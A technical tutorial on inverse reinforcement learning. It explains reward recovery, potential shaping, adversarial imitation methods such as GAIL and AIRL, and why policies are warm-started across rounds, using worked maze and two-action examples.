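# Policy optimisation and reward transfer in inverse reinforcement learning

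## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and what the reward is for

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded states and actions of an expert such as a human driver or pilot. The output is a function that scores situations or actions so that the expert's behaviour gets a high total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that scores highly.

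Writing the reward by hand is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and some reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could write down the weights for these factors. Engineers tend to adjust such weights until the behaviour looks right, but recording a competent driver is much easier than setting them by hand. Researchers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres and to predict taxi routes.

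Most of these methods produce a reward and a policy trained on it. The policy may perform very well even when the reward is useless on its own. Explaining how this can happen requires a few definitions.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. A robot in a small maze can illustrate its parts. The maze's bottom row consists of cells 1, 2, 3 and the goal, from left to right. Cell 4 is above cell 2, and cell 5 is above cell 3. A wall separates cells 4 and 5, so both are dead ends.

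The six cells are the *states*, and the *actions* are north, south, east and west. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Here, moving east from cell 2 always leads to cell 3, and moving into a wall leaves the robot where it was. On a slippery floor, the same action might work only nine times in ten. The *reward* is a number for each step, here 1 for entering the goal, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. In this example, γ = 0.9.

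A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A robot that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal collects its only reward on the third step, for a return of 0.81. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The *action-value function* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards:

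Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E the average over the dynamics. The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In the maze, it takes the robot straight to the goal, and its values are 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. Cell 4 is also worth 0.81, since the robot has to come back through cell 2. Going north from cell 2 has an action value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and an advantage of 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. Going east has an advantage of zero, as every optimal action does.

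### From reward to policy and back

The forward problem is to find an optimal policy for a known reward. The inverse problem is to find the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given the process without its reward. Arora and Doshi (2018) define the task this way in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as reinforcement learning with input and output reversed.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three of the field's early algorithms. The Gradient's 2018 introduction, *Learning from humans*, credits them with the claim behind much of the later work, that the reward, rather than a policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task. Abbeel and Ng use the same words but call the idea a presupposition of reinforcement learning, which is more accurate because nobody had proved it.

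A policy is specific to one environment. Arora and Doshi explain that even slightly more noise in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward stays valid and at most needs extending to new states. In the maze, rearranging the walls can make "go east in cell 2" wrong, but "reach the goal" still applies.

That argument is about the true reward, and an inferred reward may differ from it. Behaviour shows only which actions the expert chose, and very different rewards can make those actions optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits any demonstrations.

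Demonstrations can also be used in a way that takes less computation. Lecture notes from Stanford divide imitation learning into methods that copy the expert's policy directly and methods that first recover the expert's reward. The simplest direct method is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct label, as one would train an image classifier. It needs no model of the dynamics and no reinforcement learning, but it doesn't recover a reward. The result is a map from states to actions, with the weaknesses of any policy. For example, if the expert always walks 1, 2, 3, goal, the clone has no data for cells 4 and 5.

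### Soft-optimal policies and potential shaping

Real experts make mistakes, and a strictly optimal policy gives a mistake probability zero. A single wrong turn in the recordings would then rule out every reward under which that turn was wrong. The most popular formulation, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, avoids this by modelling the expert as a *soft-optimal policy*. Such a policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive its form:

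π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here Q and V are "soft" versions of the earlier functions. Q keeps its definition, and V becomes

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

so that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials stands in for the maximum over actions. Subtracting V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Better actions are more probable, and every action keeps some chance. If the soft value of east exceeds that of north by 1, the robot goes east about 2.7 times as often as north; a lead of 3 makes it about 20 times.

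The size of the reward now matters, because multiplying it by ten makes a soft-optimal policy less random, while a strictly optimal policy stays the same. The all-zero reward also no longer fits every behaviour. It leaves only the entropy bonus to maximise, so the model predicts an expert who acts as randomly as possible, which a purposeful expert does not do.

One large ambiguity survives. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, with Φ = 0 where a run ends, and replace the reward R by

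R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Along a run, the discounted extra terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every run from the same starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, whatever the robot does on the way. The paper also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the process, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive constant can make a bad policy optimal.

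Gleave and Toyer prove in a few lines that shaping also leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged. Shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so it doesn't change their difference, which alone determines the policy.

If the potential is the maze's optimal value function, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the step into the goal earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Going north from cell 2 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The shaped reward equals the advantage, so right moves earn zero and wrong ones immediately earn a negative reward. This can speed up learning because the robot gets feedback at every step instead of only at the exit. But no number in the new reward marks the goal any more. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of reward heavily entangled because it measures each action against the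 optimal policy for one particular environment.

### Three uses of the result

After training, a practitioner has a *learner policy*, which was trained alongside the reward, and a *frozen reward*, which no longer changes. The practitioner can keep the policy and discard the reward, which is plain imitation. In retraining, a *fresh agent*, a newly initialised policy, learns from the frozen reward in the original environment. In transfer, the most ambitious option, a fresh agent learns from it in an environment whose dynamics, layout or agent body has changed.

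How accurate a recovered reward has to be depends on its intended use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state the condition precisely in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the outcome one wants from it, such as an optimal policy for some environment. The data suffice if, for all pairs of rewards, f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). A recovered reward may therefore be wrong, as long as its errors don't affect the intended use.

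A learner can imitate an expert well despite almost any error in the reward it recovers. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, w·φ(s), with features such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane". Let μ(π) be the expected discounted sum of the features under a policy π, so that the policy's expected return is w·μ(π). If μ(π) is within a distance ε of the expert's feature totals, the two returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector w of length at most 1. The learner therefore does about as well as the expert whatever the true weights are, so its success is not evidence of what they are. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may never recover the expert's reward.

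Generative adversarial imitation learning, a method from 2016, is a more extreme case. It trains the learner policy against a *discriminator*, a classifier that separates expert behaviour from learner behaviour and whose output serves as the reward. Fu and colleagues point out that once the learner copies the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. A new agent trained on that constant reward would learn nothing about the task.

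If the expert is soft-optimal for the frozen reward, solving the forward problem again in the same environment must recover the expert's policy, so retraining should be only a little harder than imitation. A good learner policy does not establish that this condition holds, because the learner can match the expert without being optimal for the final reward. A fresh agent also starts with random behaviour, so it spends its early training in places like cells 4 and 5, where the expert never went and a trained learner no longer goes. Gleave and Toyer note that rewards that fit the same demonstrations can disagree about the best action in such unobserved states. *EvIL* (2024) reports that failures of this kind occur in practice, even in the original environment.

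The *retraining test* checks for them by training a fresh agent on the frozen reward in the original environment and scoring it on the true reward. Comparing the two reward functions number by number would be simpler, but Arora and Doshi explain that it misleads because two rewards can differ everywhere and share an optimal policy, or agree almost everywhere and produce quite different behaviour. They prefer to compare the value of the expert's policy with the value of the policy that the learned reward produces, both under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, which limits the test to the laboratory. Fu and colleagues, for instance, train an artificial expert on a known reward and then hide that reward from the method under study.

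Transfer is the use that the claim about rewards originally promised, and it is the most demanding. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) illustrates the difference with a robot that learns to bake a cake from an expert. If the robot will work in the expert's kitchen, it only needs to behave correctly there, and two rewards that agree on that behaviour are interchangeable. A new kitchen may offer options that the old one lacked, and there the two rewards can lead to different behaviour. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses two typical test cases, a maze whose central wall has moved and a simulated four-legged ant that must find a new gait after losing the use of its front legs. Moving from a simulator to a real robot is also a case of transfer, because their dynamics never match exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification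 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how experts behave, no guarantee of robust transfer is possible when the dynamics change, or even when only the discount factor does.

The small maze shows how such a transfer can go wrong. Suppose the wall between cells 4 and 5 is moved to between cells 2 and 3, so that the route to the goal becomes 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. Suppose also that the recovered reward is the advantage from the old maze, stored as one number for each cell and action. This reward passes the retraining test in the old maze. In the new one, going east from cell 2 still earns 0 every time, although the robot only bumps into the wall. The detour earns −0.171 for going north from cell 2 and then −0.081 for going east from cell 4, which was a push against a wall in the old maze. A fresh agent that maximises this reward therefore stays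 in cell 2 and keeps pushing east, as would a behavioural clone of the old expert. An agent that maximised the true reward would go through cells 4 and 5, for a return from cell 2 of about 0.73.

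## How the loop alternates between reward and policy

A soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, so each candidate reward implies a probability for the recorded demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Improving a candidate reward requires working out how an agent would behave under it, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

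### The maximum-entropy gradient

Let r_θ(s,a) be a reward with adjustable parameters θ, such as feature weights or the weights of a neural network. Under the soft-optimal model, the log-probability of an expert's action is Q(s,a) − V(s). Gleave and Toyer add up these terms along a run and multiply the one at time t by γᵗ, so that the sum lines up with a return. Since Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, each step contributes about

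r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The values cancel along the run just as potentials do in shaping. For a fixed starting state s₀, and up to a constant that doesn't depend on θ, this leaves

L(θ) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − V_θ(s₀)

The step is exact if the recorded next states occur as often as the dynamics predict, which is only roughly true for a finite set of demonstrations. L is high when the reward gives the expert a high return and a soft-optimal agent could not expect much more from the same start. Raising the reward for all behaviour therefore does not increase L, because it raises V_θ(s₀) as well.

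To climb L, one needs its gradient. V is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and its derivative is the average of the derivatives of Q, weighted by the policy's own action probabilities. The derivative of Q is the derivative of the reward plus γ times that of the next V. Substituting one into the other all the way along the run gives

∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_π_θ[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)]

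where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. If the reward is a table with one number per state and action, this is simply the expert's discounted visits to each entry minus the learner's. An update raises the reward where the expert goes more often than π_θ does, and lowers it where the expert goes less often. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the difference between the two sets of feature totals, and it vanishes when they match.

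The expert term comes from the recordings. The learner term is an average over the behaviour of π_θ, so computing it requires solving the forward problem for r_θ, and that solution is out of date as soon as θ changes.

### Two rounds by hand

Take a problem with a single choice between actions a and b, after which the run ends. The expert picks a 90% of the time. The reward is a pair of numbers, one for each action, starting at (0, 0), and the step size is 1. With nothing after the choice, the soft-optimal probability of a depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

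π(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

When the rewards are (0, 0), the policy picks a with probability 0.50. The expert picks it with probability 0.90, so the gradient is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for a and 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 for b. The first update moves the rewards to (0.40, −0.40), a gap of 0.80.

Solving the forward problem for the new rewards gives π(a) = 0.69. The gradient shrinks to 0.21 and −0.21, the rewards move to (0.61, −0.61), and the gap becomes 1.22. Under these rewards, π(a) = 0.77. The steps keep shrinking in further rounds, and the gap approaches ln 9 = 2.20. At that gap, the policy picks action a nine times as often as action b, and the gradient is zero.

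Only the gap between the two actions' rewards is meaningful. Starting from (0, 0), the rewards settle at about (1.10, −1.10). Starting from (5, 5), they would settle at about (6.10, 3.90), which fits the expert equally well. The second pair is the first with 5 added to both rewards, a simple case of potential shaping.

If the loop skipped the policy step and kept the learner at 50%, the gradient would stay at 0.40. The gap would grow by 0.80 every round, pass 2.20 in the third, and keep growing without limit. The learner term can bring the gradient to zero, and so stop the reward updates, only if the loop also updates the policy as the reward changes.

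### The same problem as a game

The alternation can also be described as a game. Let J(π,r) be the expected return of policy π under reward r, and π_E the expert's policy. *EvIL* states the problem as

min over π, max over r: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

One optimiser, the policy player, adjusts the learner to shrink the gap between the expert's return and the learner's. The other, the reward player, adjusts the reward to widen that gap. The rewards need a limit, here −1 to 1, because otherwise the reward player could inflate any gap by scaling up the reward.

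In the example, when the learner picks *a* 50% of the time, the gap is widest under the reward (1, −1), where it is 0.8. When the learner picks *a* 90% of the time, the gap is zero for every reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows that for rewards linear in features, with weight vectors of length at most 1, the widest gap equals the distance between the expert's and the learner's feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng's method reduces.

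The game is at an equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In this plain version, a learner that picks a 90% of the time can be at equilibrium only if a and b have the same reward, since otherwise it would do better to always choose the action with the higher reward. The equilibrium reward is therefore flat. If the policy player gets an entropy bonus and the limit on the rewards is loose enough, a 90/10 split is the best response to a reward gap of ln 9, so the equilibrium reward reflects the expert's preference.

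Ho and Ermon prove more generally that, with the entropy bonus, the reward found by inverse reinforcement learning and the policy that reinforcement learning finds for it form an equilibrium. If the reward can be any function of state and action, that policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert. But if the expert's behaviour is known only from a finite set of recordings, a learner that matched them exactly would never enter a situation missing from them. Practical methods therefore restrict the reward, or penalise some rewards more than others.

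### Nested loops

Early algorithms solve the policy problem fully before every reward update. Each round of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning uses the feature totals of the expert and of all policies found so far to find the weight vector under which the expert beats every policy by the widest margin. It then finds an optimal policy for the corresponding reward and adds that policy's feature totals to the list. The loop stops when the widest margin falls below a tolerance ε. Some mixture of the policies found, with one drawn at random at the start of each run, then has feature totals within ε of the expert's.

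In the two-action example, with one feature per action, suppose the first policy is a coin flip. The expert beats it by the widest margin under weights proportional to (1, −1), and the optimal policy for that reward always picks a. No weights now make the expert strictly better than both policies, so the loop stops. A mixture that uses "always a" in 80% of runs and the coin flip in the other 20% picks a 90% of the time, as the expert does. However, the only reward the loop optimised a policy for ranks a above b, so a new agent trained on it would always pick a. The guarantee covers the mixture of policies, and no single reward the loop finds has to explain the expert's behaviour.

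Brian Ziebart's maximum-entropy method, from 2008, follows the gradient derived above. In the causal-entropy form that Gleave and Toyer give, each round takes in the current θ, the demonstrations and a full model of the dynamics:

1. Soft value iteration computes Q from the current reward and an estimate of V, recomputes V as the log-sum-exp of Q, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. This gives π_θ.
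2. Rolling π_θ forward through the dynamics gives its expected discounted visits to each state and action.
3. The gradient compares these visits with the expert's, and θ moves one small step along it.

Each round keeps only the new θ. Ho and Ermon identify this procedure as *dual ascent*, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. Here the learner's visits must equal the expert's, and the rewards set the penalty for violating that constraint. Each round solves the problem with the current rewards, then raises the reward wherever the learner visits less often than the expert.

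Economists developed the same structure independently. John Rust's 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm, which he applied to decisions about replacing bus engines, adjusts reward parameters in an outer loop and solves for the values in an inner one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and a standard econometric model of repeated choices are the same model.

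Kang also explains why this doesn't scale. Each sweep of soft value iteration visits every state and action, and the number of states on a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints has at least fourteen state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With ten grid points per variable, that is 10¹⁴ states, and each reward update requires many sweeps over them. The method also requires known or estimated dynamics, and errors in the estimate carry over into the values.

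### Guided cost learning

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) wanted to train real robot arms from raw states, with a neural network for the reward and no model of the dynamics. Solving the forward problem before each reward update, even approximately, was impractical, so they nested the reward updates inside a single policy search. They write in terms of costs, which are negative rewards.

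Importance sampling allows an unfinished policy to supply the learner term. In an environment with deterministic dynamics, the soft-optimal policy produces a run τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the run's total reward. If the available policy instead produces runs with probability q(τ), each sampled run gets the weight exp(R(τ))/q(τ), divided by the sum of these weights over all samples. With enough samples, the weighted average is correct for any q that gives every possible run some chance.

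After the first round of the example, the rewards are (0.40, −0.40), but the policy may still be picking action a half the time. Each sample of a gets the weight exp(0.40)/0.5 = 2.98, and each sample of b gets exp(−0.40)/0.5 = 1.34. The weighted share of a is 2.98/(2.98 + 1.34) = 0.69, the same as solving the forward problem gave. This takes few samples with two actions, but when runs are long and the space is large, a poor sampling distribution q almost never produces the runs that have most of the weight. The policy therefore still has to improve, though a few steps per round can be enough.

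Each round of guided cost learning starts with a policy, a reward network and a store of earlier samples. It runs the policy on the robot and adds the new runs to the store. It then updates the reward network with the weighted gradient, using demonstrations and stored samples. Finally, it takes a step of limited size to improve the policy under the new reward, and passes the policy, reward network and store to the next round.

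Finn and colleagues compared their method with earlier methods that draw all their samples from one fixed distribution. The simulated tasks were navigating around obstacles, reaching with an arm, and inserting a peg into a hole. Drawing more samples generally did not improve the earlier methods, because the samples all came from the same distribution. This is good evidence that the policy steps are needed to estimate the learner term, as well as to produce a usable final policy.

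The formula exp(R(τ)) can lead to wrong predictions when the dynamics are random. Gleave and Toyer describe a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a penalty of −100 otherwise. A model based on the formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can obtain in exchange for a small fixed reduction in reward. It can therefore predict that the agent takes the shortcut even when a safe route has a higher expected return.

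### GAIL and the discriminator that goes flat

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, replaces the weighted gradient with a discriminator. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, where the discriminator is trained against a generator, a network that learns to produce samples resembling real data. In GAIL the policy takes the generator's place. Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that it came from the learner, so their formulas look mirrored.)

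Each round starts by running the current policy to collect fresh state-action pairs. One gradient step then raises the discriminator's output D(s,a) on expert pairs and lowers it on the learner's pairs. Next, one policy step increases the expected return under the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), within a limit on how far the policy may change. The next round starts from the updated policy and discriminator.

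The best possible discriminator has a simple form. Suppose the expert produces a certain pair with frequency p and the learner with frequency q. The discriminator's objective at that pair is

p log D + q log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives D = p/(p + q). While the learner in the example picks a and b equally often, the best discriminator outputs 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for a and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for b, and the rewards are 1.03 and 0.18. These rewards push the learner towards a. Once the learner picks action a 90% of the time, p equals q for both actions, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for each, and both rewards are ln 2 = 0.69. Because the rewards are now equal, they no longer favour a or indicate which action the expert preferred.

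With an ideal discriminator, GAIL trains the policy to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions of visits, which is zero only when the two are identical. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine control tasks, and it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward had taken, whereas a nested loop runs a full policy search at every reward update.

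Kang explains that the discriminator's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), equal the logarithm of p/q, so they measure only where the current learner differs from the expert. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on eight of their nine tasks, and for those the plain game predicts a flat reward once the learner matches the expert. Training stops short of a perfect match, so the final discriminator, which supplies the frozen reward, is never exactly flat. Its remaining structure reflects the last learner's mistakes and, in some cases, overfitting to particular demonstrations.

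A flat reward can still produce behaviour that looks competent. At D = 0.5 the agent receives 0.69 for every step, so in a task that ends when the robot falls over, it gets more reward by staying upright. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a constant positive reward can produce seemingly competent movement in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found signs of the same bias towards longer runs in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In tasks with runs of variable length, the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive, did much better than the alternatives. That advantage disappeared when they added an explicit state for finished runs, which removes the incentive to prolong them. A fresh agent's success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the frozen reward contains anything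 about the expert.

### AIRL keeps the reward inside the discriminator

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) suggested a way to keep the reward. It proved that a sample-based form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to a generative adversarial network whose discriminator also receives the generator's probability for each sample. The discriminator then doesn't have to learn how the current policy behaves, and its trainable part can represent the reward.

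That work scored entire runs. When Fu and colleagues implemented the idea, the estimates varied so much from one sample to the next that the policy learned very poorly. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, scores single state-action pairs instead:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here f is a trainable network and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of the action, which the program simply looks up. The training algorithm starts from the demonstrations, an initial policy and an initial discriminator. Each round has four steps:

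1. Run the current policy and collect its states and actions.
2. Train D by logistic regression to separate expert data from the new samples. Only f changes.
3. Set the policy's reward to log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any policy optimisation method.

Substituting the formula for D into step 3 gives f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Averaged over the policy's actions, the −log π(a|s) term is an entropy bonus, so the policy step is ordinary soft-optimal training with f as the reward.

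When the learner matches the expert, the best D is again 0.5 everywhere. This now requires exp f(s,a) = π(a|s), so f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. In the example, f(a) = ln 0.9 = −0.11 and f(b) = ln 0.1 = −2.30. The gap is ln 9, the same as in Ziebart's method. The reward from step 3, however, is f − log π = 0 for both actions. The reward to extract from AIRL is therefore the frozen f, without the policy term.

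In a multi-step problem, the logarithm of the expert's action probability is the soft advantage, Q − V. Used as a reward, it can train a new agent in the original environment, but it is the same kind of reward that kept the robot pushing against the wall in the rearranged maze. Fu and colleagues therefore added a version that splits f into a state-only reward and a shaping term.

Keeping the reward hurts imitation. Orsini and colleagues tested the log π term as an optional part of the discriminator and found that it significantly reduced the learner's performance, so someone who only wants a policy has little reason to include it.

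### What convergence guarantees

*EvIL* sorts all these methods into two groups, which correspond to nested and interleaved loops. A nested loop trains a policy to completion, or nearly so, on each candidate reward, which in effect gives every reward a retraining test. A practitioner can then compare these policies with the expert and keep the reward whose policy comes closest. *EvIL* calls this property best-iterate convergence.

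In apprenticeship learning, each reward gets an optimal policy, but matching the expert may require a mixture of these policies. Ziebart's loop has a stronger guarantee because of its entropy bonus. At convergence the gradient is zero, so the single soft-optimal policy for the final reward matches the expert's feature totals. Any other agent that solves the same forward problem will match them too.

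An interleaved loop never solves the forward problem for the reward it finally returns. The usual theory assumes that each player has *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds it does almost as well as the best single choice in hindsight. This brings the average over all rounds close to an equilibrium, but the last round can be far from it. Suppose the learner in the example alternates between picking a 95% and 85% of the time, while the reward player always responds with the reward between −1 and 1 that gives the widest gap. On average, the learner matches the expert exactly. But when it picks a 95% of the time, the reward is −1 for a and 1 for b. If the loop ends there, a fresh agent trained on the frozen reward will always choose b, which the expert chooses 10% of the time.

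Even when an interleaved loop converges, the guarantee may cover only the learned policy. GAIL's loop ends with a flat discriminator and a policy that matches the expert. AIRL's guarantee also covers f, but Kang points out that this requires the policy to have fully matched the expert and the network to be able to represent the ideal discriminator. Otherwise, f partly describes the loop's latest policy. Kang adds that alternating updates of this kind can fail to converge or can converge to a poor solution.

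Practitioners can move an interleaved loop closer to a nested one by updating the reward more slowly. Orsini and colleagues found that the best learning rate for the discriminator can be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The policy then has more time to adapt to each change in the reward, although nothing ensures that it adapts fully.

Finn and colleagues taught a real robot to pour almonds from one cup into another, then moved the target cup. When guided cost learning kept updating the reward while training for the new positions, the resulting policy succeeded in 84.7% of attempts. When they reused the reward from an earlier run and trained a policy on it without further updates, the success rate was 34%. On an easier task, placing a plate in a rack, both approaches succeeded every time. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills, the learned rewards explain the demonstrations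 only locally and are hard to optimise again from scratch. They suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward for such tasks.

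## Why the policy is carried over from one round to the next

Guided cost learning, GAIL and AIRL all start each round of policy training with the policy from the previous round, which is called a *warm start*. A cold start would instead give the policy new random parameters in every round and train it on the latest reward.

The usual reason for warm starts is to reduce the number of environment steps needed for training. Suppose a loop makes 500 reward updates, and training a policy from scratch takes 1 million steps. With cold starts, the loop needs 500 million steps. If a warm-started policy can adjust to each new reward in 5,000 steps, the loop needs 2.5 million, or 200 times fewer. These figures are illustrative, but a million steps is not a lot for training one policy. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and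 Kalousis (2020) trained experts for simulated-robot tasks that typically stopped improving after about 20 million steps.

Most of what a policy learns in such a run depends little on the latest reward update. A legged robot has to learn to stay upright before a slightly higher reward for speed can affect how it walks. If every round started with an untrained policy, the robot would have to learn to stay upright 500 times.

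### How far one reward update can move the policy

A few thousand steps are enough only if the new soft-optimal policy is close to the old one. Suppose an update changes the reward by at most e in any state and action, and let d be the largest change this causes in any soft action value Q(s,a). If every Q in a state rises by d, the log-sum-exp V(s) also rises by exactly d, so V can never change by more than d. Since Q is the reward plus γ times the average V of the next state,

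d ≤ e + γd, and therefore d ≤ e/(1 − γ)

The log-probability of an action is Q − V. Both terms can move by this amount, possibly in opposite directions, so

|log π_new(a|s) − log π_old(a|s)| ≤ 2e/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an update of e = 0.001 can change the log-probability by at most 0.2, which is a factor of 1.22. An action that the old policy chose half the time will now have a probability between 45% and 55%. With e = 0.01, the factor is 7.4, and the new probability can be anywhere from 12% to 88%. A reward change that looks small can therefore make the old policy a poor starting point when γ is close to 1.

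This worst case requires a change that raises the reward at every step after one action and lowers it at every step after another. By contrast, adding 0.01 to the reward everywhere in a task that never ends raises every action value by 1 and does not change the policy.

The bound also depends on the weight of the entropy bonus. If the weight is α instead of 1, the bound becomes 2e/(α(1 − γ)), which goes to infinity as α approaches zero. With no bonus, a tiny change in reward can change which action is best. Suppose two actions are worth 1.000 and 0.999. Raising the reward of the second by 0.002 takes its probability from 0 to 1. The old policy's return is only 0.001 lower than the new one's, but the reward update depends on which states the learner visits, and the two policies may visit entirely different states.

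*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) relies on a similar condition in a related problem, where an outer loop tunes a designer's auxiliary rewards. It starts each inner optimisation from the previous solution because, with a regularised policy, each reward update changes that solution only slightly.

Closeness alone explains only a small part of a 200-fold saving. Each sweep of soft value iteration multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach about 100, ignoring the entropy bonus. Starting from zero, it can take about 920 sweeps to bring the error below 0.01. Starting from the previous round's values after an update of e = 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 and about 230 sweeps are enough, which is a fourfold saving. The rest has to come from skipping the exploration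 that a new policy needs and from stopping before the policy has fully adapted to the new reward. Stopping early also affects the reward, because the next reward update compares the expert with a policy that lags behind the current reward.

### One policy step for each reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, take early stopping to its limit, with a single policy step per reward update, and prove that the policy can still keep up. Their method, ML-IRL, maximises the same discounted log-likelihood L(θ) as the maximum-entropy loop. Each round starts from a policy π_k and reward parameters θ_k:

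1. Compute the soft action values of π_k under the reward for θ_k.
2. Make each action's probability in the new policy π_{k+1} proportional to the exponential of its value.
3. Take one expert trajectory and one trajectory from π_{k+1}, and subtract the learner's discounted sum of reward gradients from the expert's.
4. Move θ_k by a step size α times this difference.

Step 3 uses π_{k+1} in place of the soft-optimal policy for θ_k, so any gap between the two policies biases the reward update.

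The proof follows this gap from round to round. Let δ_k be the largest difference, under the current reward, between the action values of the carried-over policy and those of the soft-optimal policy. Then

δ_k ≤ γδ_{k−1} + 2L‖θ_k − θ_{k−1}‖

where L limits how fast soft action values can change with the reward parameters. The policy step removes part of the old lag, which gives the first term, and the reward update adds new lag, which gives the second. If the reward moves slowly enough, the lag stays small. Methods of this kind are called two-timescale methods, because one variable has to settle faster than the other moves.

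For a run of K rounds, Zeng and colleagues set the reward step size to α = α₀/K^σ, with σ between 0 and 1. A small σ means large reward steps and more lag, while a σ near 1 makes the reward change too slowly to make much progress. Setting σ = ½ balances these two effects. The bounds on the average gap in log-probabilities and the average squared gradient of L then both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving them takes four times as many rounds.

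This is a stronger kind of average than the one in the no-regret theory of interleaved loops, where opposite errors in successive rounds can cancel. Here the averaged quantities are never negative, so they can't cancel. A small average means that in most rounds the policy is nearly soft-optimal for its reward and the reward has nearly stopped improving. The theorem gives no separate guarantee for the last round. It also guarantees only a point where the gradient vanishes, which may not be a global optimum when the reward is a neural network. When the reward is linear in features, L is concave and every such point is a global optimum.

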